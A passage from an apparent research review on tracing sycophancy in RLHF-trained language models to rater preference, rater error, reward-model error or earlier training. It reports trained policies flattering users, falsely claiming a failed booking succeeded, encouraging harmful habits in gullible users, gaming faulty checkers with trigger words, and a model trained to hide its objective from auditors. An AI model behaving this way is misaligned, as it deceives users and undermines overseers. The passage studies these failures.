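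Policies trained on identical data also differ by chance, so each version needs several training runs. Suppose the sycophancy rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Two single runs would then differ by 4 points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. With ten runs of each version, the averages would rarely differ that much by chance.

Researchers have tried four kinds of change:

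| Change | What it alters | What it shows if sycophancy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the same pairs | The raters' verdicts | The old verdicts contributed to the sycophancy |
| Add counterfactual pairs, in which researchers have added the feature to one response | The comparisons the reward model learns from | More data can correct the reward model |
| Add synthetic examples | The responses the policy imitates | More training can correct the policy |
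| Penalize the behavior | The reward | A large enough penalty can outweigh other incentives |

Only relabeling replaces a suspected cause. The other changes push against the behavior and may reduce it whatever produced it.

### Relabeling the same pairs

To test for rater error, researchers could collect both quick and informed judgments on an existing set of response pairs, train a reward model on each set of judgments, and optimize the same starting policy against each reward model. If the informed judgments led to a less sycophantic policy, rater error would be part of the cause of the sycophancy.

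*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) extends this design to policy training, but with a language model as the new rater. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 label existing preference datasets. They trained some reward models on its labels and others on the original human labels, then used reinforcement learning to train policies from the same supervised model. Using an AI rater changes the preferences behind the labels as well as the knowledge. An AI rater may recognize more false claims than a person does and still favor flattery more, as the commercial models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

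*HRLAIF* (2024) compares ordinary and hybrid methods of AI labeling. The ordinary labels matched human preferences well on some kinds of prompts and poorly on others. The hybrid method made the labels more reliable, and the paper reports that the policy was more helpful and less harmful after reinforcement learning. Better labels can therefore improve a policy, although neither measure tests for sycophancy.

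In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), an AI labeler guided by safety rules relabeled Anthropic's preference data. The researchers trained reward models on the same pairs with the old and new labels, twice for each dataset size, and tested them on the safety part of a benchmark. The models trained on the new labels scored higher in most cases. The comparison covered only reward models, and benchmark scores don't reliably predict the policy that a reward model will produce.

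Training the raters can also make a learned reward model better or worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared how three groups chose between the same pairs of short segments of behavior. One group was taught to judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible behavior. Another was taught to judge it by the reward earned within the segment, and a control group was taught neither rule. Reward functions learned from the regret group's choices led to near-optimal behavior more often than those learned from the control group's. Teaching the reward rule gave comparatively poor results. The experiment did not use language-model responses.

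Another option is to delay the rating. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot's advice until the product arrives. In *RLHS* (2025), a real or simulated user acts on the advice and sees a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned several open models with this kind of feedback. They argue that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising users' expectations, and that hindsight ratings should remove much of that incentive. Collecting immediate and delayed ratings from the same users would label the same conversations twice, which is close to the ideal experiment.

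Before retraining, it helps to know why the new verdicts differ from the old ones. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers estimated how each label affected the reward model to find suspicious labels in Anthropic's data. They then judged the answer pairs with those labels without seeing the original verdicts. In some pairs, the original rater had rejected an accurate answer for a wordy or misleading one, or chosen a sycophantic answer over a more objective one. The researchers acknowledge that such verdicts may depend on what a rater considers helpful.

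*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes a re-annotation project that separated mistakes by the original raters from differences in criteria, such as a preference for a casual or a professional tone. When annotators left no note explaining their verdict, the researchers counted the case as a mistake because the mistake was usually obvious, but they may have misclassified some differences in taste this way. Retraining on all the new labels at once would combine the effects of fixing mistakes and changing criteria. A developer could instead correct only the clear factual mistakes, retrain, and then change the remaining labels in a separate run.

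Changing which pairs are in the dataset creates a similar problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human annotators to verify preference labels under a strict protocol, but it also selected new pairs resembling those the reward model got wrong, so an improvement could come from the labels, the selection or both.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models that favored features such as jargon more than people did. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and labeled the chosen response as better than the rewritten one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

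The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed. The effect varied widely between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The reward models already chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, so training them to score flattery lower moved them further from human judgments. This change overrides the raters' preferences rather than correcting a reward-model error about them, though a developer who thinks people like flattery too much might welcome it.

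The new pairs also can't establish where a bias came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect imbalances in the original data. For example, when only one of two responses used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. But the added pairs would also discourage a bias that the reward model had inherited from its pretrained language model. The pairs don't isolate the feature either, because the rewritten response was already the worse one, and a reward model can often rank the pair correctly from that response's other faults.

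Removing the imbalance would better test its role. Suppose the response with jargon won 544 pairs and lost 456. Researchers could drop 88 of the wins at random, leaving 456 of each, and train a new reward model from the same pretrained model. For comparison, they would train another after dropping 88 pairs at random from all 1,000. If only the balanced data removed the bias, the imbalance would be its cause. They would then need to train policies against both reward models, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do.

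### Adding synthetic examples

Wei and colleagues trained the policy directly on examples in which the user's opinion gives no clue to the right answer. They turned labeled texts from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as "'this movie is great' expresses positive sentiment." In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true, and the model learned to give the correct answer.

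Wei and colleagues began with 100,000 prompts and removed those whose claims the model misclassified when the prompt included no user opinion. A model that can't classify a claim correctly has no way to predict whether the user is right about it, so training on that claim may teach it to answer at random. They then fine-tuned Google's instruction-tuned models for 1,000 steps on five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data.

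On questions of opinion, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with false sums endorsed by a mathematics professor and became almost perfectly accurate. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with every false sum. It may have been unable to distinguish true claims from false ones, in which case removing the claims it got wrong from the training data would have left only those it had guessed correctly by chance.

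A model could earn the near-perfect scores by disagreeing with every sum. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because the models couldn't identify them consistently even without a user's opinion. The improvement on questions of opinion may also have been narrow. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes it as an average reduction of 20% on questions about language research, with no improvement on philosophy or politics. If Wei and colleagues averaged over all three sets of questions, the two accounts are compatible, because 20% on one set and nothing on the others averages about 7%. The training prompts closely resembled the questions about language research, which could explain why the models improved there.

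Wei and colleagues also trained models without filtering out the misjudged claims. The 62-billion-parameter model then behaved erratically on false sums, whereas it was almost perfect with the full filter. This comparison shows why the remedy worked, but not why the models were sycophantic to begin with. Google had not trained these models on preference data, so the remedy can't have worked by correcting such data. It might work equally well on a model that had learned sycophancy from its raters.

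### Penalizing agreement in the reward

Papadatos and Freedman left the labels alone and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\, S(x,y)$$

Here $S$ is a sycophancy score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The score comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probe on about 400 examples. Some showed a model agreeing with a user who was right, and these were labeled as not sycophantic because the probe would otherwise have learned to treat all agreement as sycophancy. They set $\lambda$ so that, across responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

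They tested the penalty with best-of-n sampling, choosing from up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. They measured feedback sycophancy as how much more often comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As n increased, this difference grew with a reward model called UltraRM but shrank when they added the penalty.

An experiment in the appendix is more useful for diagnosis. Starling-LM, a policy trained against a different reward model, gave more positive comments in 70% of cases when the user liked the poem and in 7% when the user disliked it. But OpenChat-3.5, the model it started from, was almost as sycophantic. Best-of-n sampling with Starling's reward model reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Someone who saw only that the penalty worked might have wrongly blamed the original reward, even though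 best-of-n sampling with that reward had already made the responses less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement with a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ among those responses and $m_0$ its average among the corrections. If every agreeing response loses $\lambda$ points, the exact solution for the optimized policy gives these odds of agreement:

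$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot e^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

The odds return to their starting value when the last two factors cancel, so the required penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They prove in their sixth theorem that the policy trained with this penalty has the lowest KL divergence from the ordinary optimized policy among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. The penalty changes how often the policy agrees rather than corrects, but not the relative odds of any two agreeing responses or any two corrections. The policy therefore keeps whatever else it learned from the reward within each group.

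The average difference in score can be too small a penalty. Suppose all corrections score 0, half the agreeing responses also score 0, and the other half score 5. The average difference is 2.5, but with $\beta$ = 1 the theorem requires a penalty of about 4.3, because optimization gives so much weight to the high-scoring responses. With a penalty of 2.5, the rate of agreeing responses would rise from 1% to almost 6%.

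The formula depends on the reward model's scores, not on how they arose, so the same penalty works whether agreement scores well because raters like it, because they share the user's mistake, or because the reward model inferred the wrong preferences from their choices. The penalty does not remove sycophancy from earlier training. If the starting policy agrees with 30% of false beliefs, the theorem's penalty leaves the rate at 30%.

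Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They suggest using one value of $\lambda$ for all prompts in practice, and warn that a policy may learn to exploit errors in the agreement detector. OpenAI has used a related method in a deployed model. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

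### When raters judge answers to their own prompts

Relabeling could also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. They suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. Raters may choose the response that seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may choose the response that matches their own belief. People who write a prompt containing a misconception usually hold that misconception, so of these two reasons, only the second predicts a difference between prompt writers and other raters. People may also enjoy agreement more when it is directed at them.

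To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people to write questions about topics on which misconceptions are common, and record their beliefs before they see any answers. Three raters would then compare the same two responses to each question, one agreeing with the writer's misconception and one correcting it. They would be the question's writer, someone else who shares the misconception, and someone who doesn't. Everyone would judge responses to both their own questions and other people's, so that the groups did not differ in general tastes. The invented figures below show how often each kind of rater would choose the agreeing response under each explanation.

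| Reason for choosing agreement | Author | Other rater, same belief | Other rater, different belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the rater's own belief | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| It seems kinder to the user | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| It is pleasant to receive | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Choosing a response because of a false belief is a rater error, but choosing it because it is kind or agrees with the rater is a preference. Real results would probably combine all three, and the differences might be small. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% with 80% reliability takes about 1,600 independent judgments per group.

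The conjecture is about trained models as well as raters, so the researchers would also need to train reward models and policies on equal numbers of verdicts from authors and from other raters.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging answers to their own prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that included an additional reward signal based on these clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

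The update resembled an uncontrolled experiment because it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

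OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), placed more emphasis on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an established part of how the company taught its models. The update may therefore have changed how OpenAI used these data or how much weight it gave them. Neither account includes the weights.

Withdrawing the update removed all its changes at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. OpenAI had also reduced much of the harm the night before by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. That edit left the trained weights unchanged, so it didn't remove the cause.

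The favorable user trials before release suggest that the reward at least partly reflected people's real reactions and not just a reward model's mistake. However, the trials included only a small number of users, who may not have recognized the flattery. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off but did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

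A controlled test would have started with such a measure. OpenAI could then have trained the full update with and without the new feedback signal, several times each, from the same checkpoint. The company suspected that the changes had acted in combination, so ideally it would have trained all eight combinations of feedback, memory and fresher data.

Even this would not distinguish the two parts of OpenAI's explanation, because adding any new signal can dilute the existing ones, whether or not it favors agreement. Another set of runs could replace the thumbs data with an equally weighted signal unrelated to agreement. If sycophancy still rose as much, dilution would be enough to explain the increase.

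### Tracing a habit to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious but better-documented case. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The prompt for that personality called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference.

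To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher. Mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to responses without the prompt, and that reusing the model's own responses as training examples could have reinforced it.

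This evidence points to a particular reward much more clearly than the GPT-4o account does, but OpenAI again combined several changes. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered training data containing the creature words. Mentions fell after the personality was retired, but retiring it removed a prompt that encouraged playful language and did not require retraining the model. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Its supervised training data contained many mentions of goblins, so removing the reward alone might not have been enough. To measure the reward's effect, OpenAI would need to train the same checkpoint with and without it, using the same supervised data both times.

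## Planting a known bias in the feedback

Researchers rarely know for certain why real raters preferred a bad answer. They do know if they plant a bias in the feedback themselves, for example by instructing a simulated rater to favor flattery. They can then check whether the reward model learns the bias, whether optimization amplifies it, and whether a diagnostic test identifies it. The studies of critiques used planted bugs and misleading summaries for the same purpose, but those flaws were in the responses rather than the feedback.

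### From choosing a fault to scoring the diagnosis

The fault should correspond to one possible cause. To find out whether diagnostic tests can tell the causes of flattery apart, researchers could train four models that all flatter users, each for a different reason:

| What the researchers plant | Cause | What a correct diagnosis would find |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who know that the flattering answer is wrong and choose it anyway | Rater preference | Raters keep their choices after reading a critique |
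| Fair raters who can't see the error in the flattering answer | Rater error | Raters change their choices after reading a critique |
| Fair and well-informed raters, but data in which the better answer is usually also the more flattering one | Reward-model error | The reward model favors flattery in pairs that differ only in flattery, and the raters don't |
| A starting policy that already flatters, and feedback that is neutral about flattery | Earlier training | The policy flatters about as often before reinforcement learning as after it |

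The researchers would also train control models with no planted fault. Investigators who don't know which model is which would then diagnose each one, and the researchers would count correct diagnoses, wrong ones and false alarms.

It helps if researchers can adjust the strength of the bias separately from random noise. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Each response is a list of 20 numbers, $x$, and its true score is a weighted sum of them, $w^{*\top}x$. A biased teacher uses the score

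$$r^f(x) = (w^* + \mu v)^\top x$$

where $v$ is a random direction and $\mu$ sets how far the teacher leans toward it. A separate setting controls the random noise in the annotators' choices. If $v$ is unrelated to the true weights and the lean is as strong as they are, the teacher reverses a quarter of all comparisons, and it reverses the same ones every time.

Planting a bias can also expose a diagnosis that fits the data for the wrong reason. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to propose principles that might explain a set of preferences, then keeps those that best help a model reproduce the raters' choices. If flattering answers also tend to be longer, a principle about length might reproduce many choices that raters made because of flattery. Researchers who had planted the preference for flattery would know that the length principle was wrong, but with real raters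 they couldn't be sure.

### Random flips and a consistent tilt

Raters' mistakes can be random or can lean in one direction, and the difference matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose that raters prefer the better response with probability $p$, and that a random process then reverses a share $f$ of their verdicts. The better response now wins with probability

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-2f)\,p$$

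If 20% of the labels are flipped, a response that won 90% of the time still wins 74% of the time. As long as the flip rate $f$ is below 50%, the flips don't change which response wins more often.

Now suppose that raters make no random mistakes but are drawn to flattery. In one pair out of five, the worse response flatters the user, and in those pairs the better response wins only 10% of the time. The table shows how often the better response wins:

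| Verdicts | Ordinary pairs (80% of the data) | Pairs in which the worse response flatters (20%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% random flips | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Consistent tilt | 90% | 10% | 74% |

The labels in the last two rows are equally accurate overall, but the trained policies would be very different. Suppose the starting policy writes the flattering response 10% of the time and the better one otherwise, and the reward model learns the verdicts perfectly. Solving exactly for the optimized policy with $\beta$ = 0.5, we find that it writes the flattering response 0.1% of the time with the original verdicts, 1.4% with random flips and 90% with the tilt.

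Asking more raters also reduces the errors from random flips but increases those from the tilt. If three raters judge each pair independently, the majority is right 83% of the time with random flips, up from 74% with a single rater. With the tilt, the majority is right in only 3% of the flattering pairs, down from 10%.

Random flips still make the reward model less accurate when data are limited. If raters choose the better of two responses 74% of the time instead of 90%, a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to establish which one they prefer.

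In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models stayed close to their original accuracy on two benchmarks when 25% of the training labels were corrupted at random, but learned essentially nothing when all of them were. Performance also held up under a systematic calibration error, but the experiment didn't test a preference for some feature of the responses, which is the kind of bias that would produce sycophancy.

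Real preference data probably contain both kinds of mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and so may choose the worse response on some prompts. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raters who work under the same conditions may also be biased in the same direction, in which case adding more such raters would not cancel the error.

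### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on feedback with either random or systematic errors. They used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check, and introduced the errors into the checker. With a perfect checker, the two open models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

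| Planted error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

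The policy can learn to cause systematic errors, because they depend on the response, but not random errors, which occur at the same rate whatever it writes. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, the policy learned to write such answers, and the checker soon accepted almost every wrong answer. Nearly every response then earned full reward, so the reward provided little signal for further improvement.

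The two trigger words had different effects because of the behavior that came with them. The model that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working, while the model that learned to write "python" produced what looked like code, followed by a made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing a trigger are by the true standard. Common triggers tended to cause a collapse if they went with worse answers and a stall if they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers usually died out.

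The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the checker's error rate, but the policies ended up less accurate, probably because the remaining errors all pushed them in the same direction.

Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse required a perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. A policy trained on a mixture of flawed and accurate feedback might likewise become more accurate while still flattering people.

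These experiments used a program that scored each answer 1 or 0, so they don't show how large the effects would be with human raters and a learned reward model. A reward model might fail to learn a rare bias of its raters, or might extend it to responses the raters would have judged fairly.

### Overoptimization with noisy simulated raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately made simulated raters noisy and found that the noise helped produce overoptimization. They wanted a cheap substitute for crowdworkers, so they wrote 13 prompts that had GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model choose between responses. They told one of these simulated raters to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. They also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random to imitate people's inconsistency, then trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter model.

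The policies' win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued when the feedback came from people or the noisy simulated raters, but kept rising when it came from a single GPT-4 prompt with no flipped labels. Dubois and colleagues attributed the difference to variability in the verdicts. A person's verdict differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy simulated raters and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

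Variety among raters and random flips are different things, however, and an experiment in the appendix separated them using best-of-n sampling:

| Simulated raters | Random flips | Did quality eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | No | No |
| 13 prompts | No | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | Yes | Apparently |
| 13 prompts | Yes | Yes, most strongly |

The flips were therefore the main cause, and a varied pool of raters was not enough by itself. Quality did not fall with 17.5% flips, but it fell with 25% and fell further with 35%.

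Flipping 25% of the verdicts doesn't change which response the raters prefer on average, so the decline can't have come from a shared bias. The reward model was trained on only about 10,000 comparisons, and the flips made some of its scores too high by chance. Best-of-n sampling then selected the responses with those scores. This counts as reward-model error caused by inconsistent raters, and the remedy would be more verdicts rather than different raters.

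Overoptimization doesn't require noisy labels, since Gao and colleagues found it using a gold model whose labels were always consistent. Training on labels from AlpacaFarm's noise-free raters might also have led to overoptimization with a smaller reward model or more optimization.

Another weakness of the noise-free result is that the single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the training feedback and judged the policies, so anything it wrongly rated higher counted as an improvement. Greater length may be an example. People chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%, and best-of-16 sampling raised the average response length from 278 to 570 characters.

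The single prompt still produced useful training feedback. Human judges preferred the policy trained on that feedback over a reference model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the policy trained with the noisy simulated raters, 44% for the supervised model that both policies started from, and 55% for a policy trained on human feedback. The noisy raters imitated human inconsistency better but produced the worse policy, so a simulator that is good for studying failures may be a poor source of training data.

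### Users who reward bad advice

Random flips affect every response alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead planted faults in the feedback that a policy could exploit. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In most scenarios, the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

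The scenarios contained different faults. In one, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This scenario was designed to produce rater error. In another, users described a harmful habit such as gambling and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. These ratings are closer to rater preference, although a real person might reject the same encouragement after thinking it over. The policy learned harmful behavior from both faults within a few rounds of training, so an observer could not tell from the behavior alone which fault caused it.

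Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. In the conversations about harmful habits, background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rated encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage the susceptible users' habits and give the rest appropriate advice.

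Pooled feedback would probably have hidden such a small group. If 98% of raters choose the sound advice nine times out of ten and the other 2% never do, raters still choose it in 88% of comparisons. But the policy had information about each user, and each user's rating applied to that user's own conversation, so the policy could learn a separate behavior for each group. When hired raters judge responses, the policy usually has no information about them, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

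Averages can also hide the resulting behavior. If 2% of users are susceptible and a policy gives harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful advice. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests.

Describing some users as gullible may have made the target too obvious, so the researchers also ran a version in which both kinds of user began with identical messages. The policy had to infer the kind of user from the rest of the conversation. It learned to distinguish them, but not reliably. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

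Filtering out bad examples didn't always help. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data in the booking scenario, the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to talk users out of booking at all. The planted fault remained, since users still disliked hearing about errors. A developer who looked only for lies might have thought the filter had removed the cause.

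The experiments show what training on such feedback can produce, but they don't measure how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues set up the booking tool to always fail and the simulated users to like bad advice. They did not use real people, citing cost and ethical problems. They pointed to the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but the dispute over its missing information makes that support weaker than it seemed at the time.

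### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a planted bias. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to hide these biases, and researchers then tried to discover its hidden objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) used a version built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and reports that standard auditing techniques never succeeded on it. Because the biases are fictional, a reader can't recognize them from the model's answers alone.

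Diff Mining looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely. It recovered several of the individual biases. The word "AI" was also prominent in its results, which pointed to the biases' common theme. The biases it found depended on the text the researchers used for the search.

However, no rater in this experiment gave biased ratings. The researchers directly taught the model a goal, which was to get high scores from reward models that supposedly favored certain kinds of responses. An investigator can uncover that goal without working out whether raters, a reward model or earlier training was responsible for it. The experiment is therefore a good test of methods for finding hidden behavior, but it provides little evidence about methods for tracing behavior to its source.

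Such tests must also count false alarms. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gave models hidden preferences, such as for owls or the soft drink Fanta, and had an automated auditor interview them. In about a quarter of the sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If one positive session were enough to flag a model, ten independent sessions would raise this false alarm 94% of the time. The paper instead measured how often separate sessions identified the same preference. This measure is better, but the false alarm about nuclear energy also recurred, so investigators still need to know what the auditor reports about models with no planted preference.

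### How far the results carry over to people

Experimenters tend to give simulated raters faults that are easy to program. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which is about learning preferences over sequences of behavior, follows a common design with five faults: short-sightedness, randomness, mistakes, skipped comparisons and ties. None of these would make a rater enjoy praise or trust a confident tone, so a diagnostic test could detect all five and still miss the faults most likely to cause sycophancy.

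Simulated people also differ from real ones in unplanned ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, showed less frustration, and gave more positive feedback. This could bias a study of flattery in either direction. Generous raters may overlook flaws that would annoy people, but if they give nearly everything a high rating, there is less room for flattery to raise it.

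The errors also vary in direction, so researchers can't correct for them by shifting every result the same way. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated how often AI agents succeeded with American participants on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Agreement with people on average is weak evidence that a simulated rater makes the same mistakes as people. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), and they ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people. But the simulated raters also favored whichever response came first and responses from the model that powered them. The best KL penalty for PPO was a tenth as large with simulated feedback as with human feedback, so a simulation may show that overoptimization occurs but not how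 much optimization it takes with human feedback.

Even a realistic simulation may make diagnosis look too easy. Researchers usually plant one strong bias and know what it is, whereas real data may contain several weak biases that overlap. Biased models may also be less common in practice than in experiments. Suppose a method detects 80% of planted biases and raises a false alarm for 25% of unbiased models. If half the models in the experiment have a planted bias, 76% of the method's positive results are correct. If only one real model in ten has such a bias, 26% are correct.

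Researchers can reduce the problem by planting faults in the feedback of real people. For example, they could randomly choose half of the raters and not show them the web pages that a model used to write its answers. The researchers would know exactly what information those raters lacked, and the judgments would otherwise still be human.

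## Why the causes cannot be fully separated

When researchers plant a single bias in the feedback, they know the right diagnosis in advance, but a failure that arises from real feedback may not have a single right diagnosis. Different mixtures of preference and error can lead to exactly the same choices, a failure may need several causes at once, and some raters may have no settled preference until somebody asks them.

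### Choices that fit more than one explanation

Suppose one rater wants true answers but can't check them, so they take fluent writing as a sign of truth, while another rater just wants fluent writing. Fluency, $f$, runs from 0 to 10. The first rater values a true answer at 10 points and a false one at 0, and believes that an answer has an $f/10$ chance of being true, so the answer is worth $f$ points to them. It is also worth $f$ points to the second rater. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives both raters the same probability of choosing one answer over another, and no number of comparisons can show whether a rater prefers fluency or mistakes it for truth.

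Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into choices and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi$, which covers the person's choices in every possible situation:

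$$p(R) = \pi$$

A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behavior. For any behavior $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. So even someone who knew every choice a rater would ever make couldn't use those choices alone to rule out any theory of what the rater wants.

Many of these theories are absurd, and it is natural to hope that the simplest one will be sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd theories are among the simplest:

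- The rater wants nothing and chooses out of fixed habit.
- The rater wants to make exactly the choices they make, and never errs.
- The rater wants the opposite of every choice they make, and always errs.

Any theory has to contain enough information to reproduce the rater's choices. These three theories contain almost nothing else, so no other theory can be much shorter.

Simplicity also can't separate a sensible theory from its mirror image. If $-p$ is a planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then acts like $p$, then

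$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A rater who wants true answers and usually picks them makes the same choices as one who wants false answers but usually picks true ones by mistake. These two explanations of the choices are about equally simple, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

These results depend on using a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible theory is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on that conjecture.

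*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, points out that in science it often doesn't matter which of two theories is right if they make identical predictions. But a developer who concludes that raters want truth will train a different model from one who concludes that they want fluency, even though both conclusions predict the raters' choices perfectly.

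Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and infer from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the winning cards. In this situation the two goals are opposites, yet they lead to the same choice.

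In practice, people could learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she already knows Bob's hand. Comparing quick judgments with informed ones applies the same idea. A critique would separate the two raters because the one who wants the truth would stop choosing fluent falsehoods, while the other would not.

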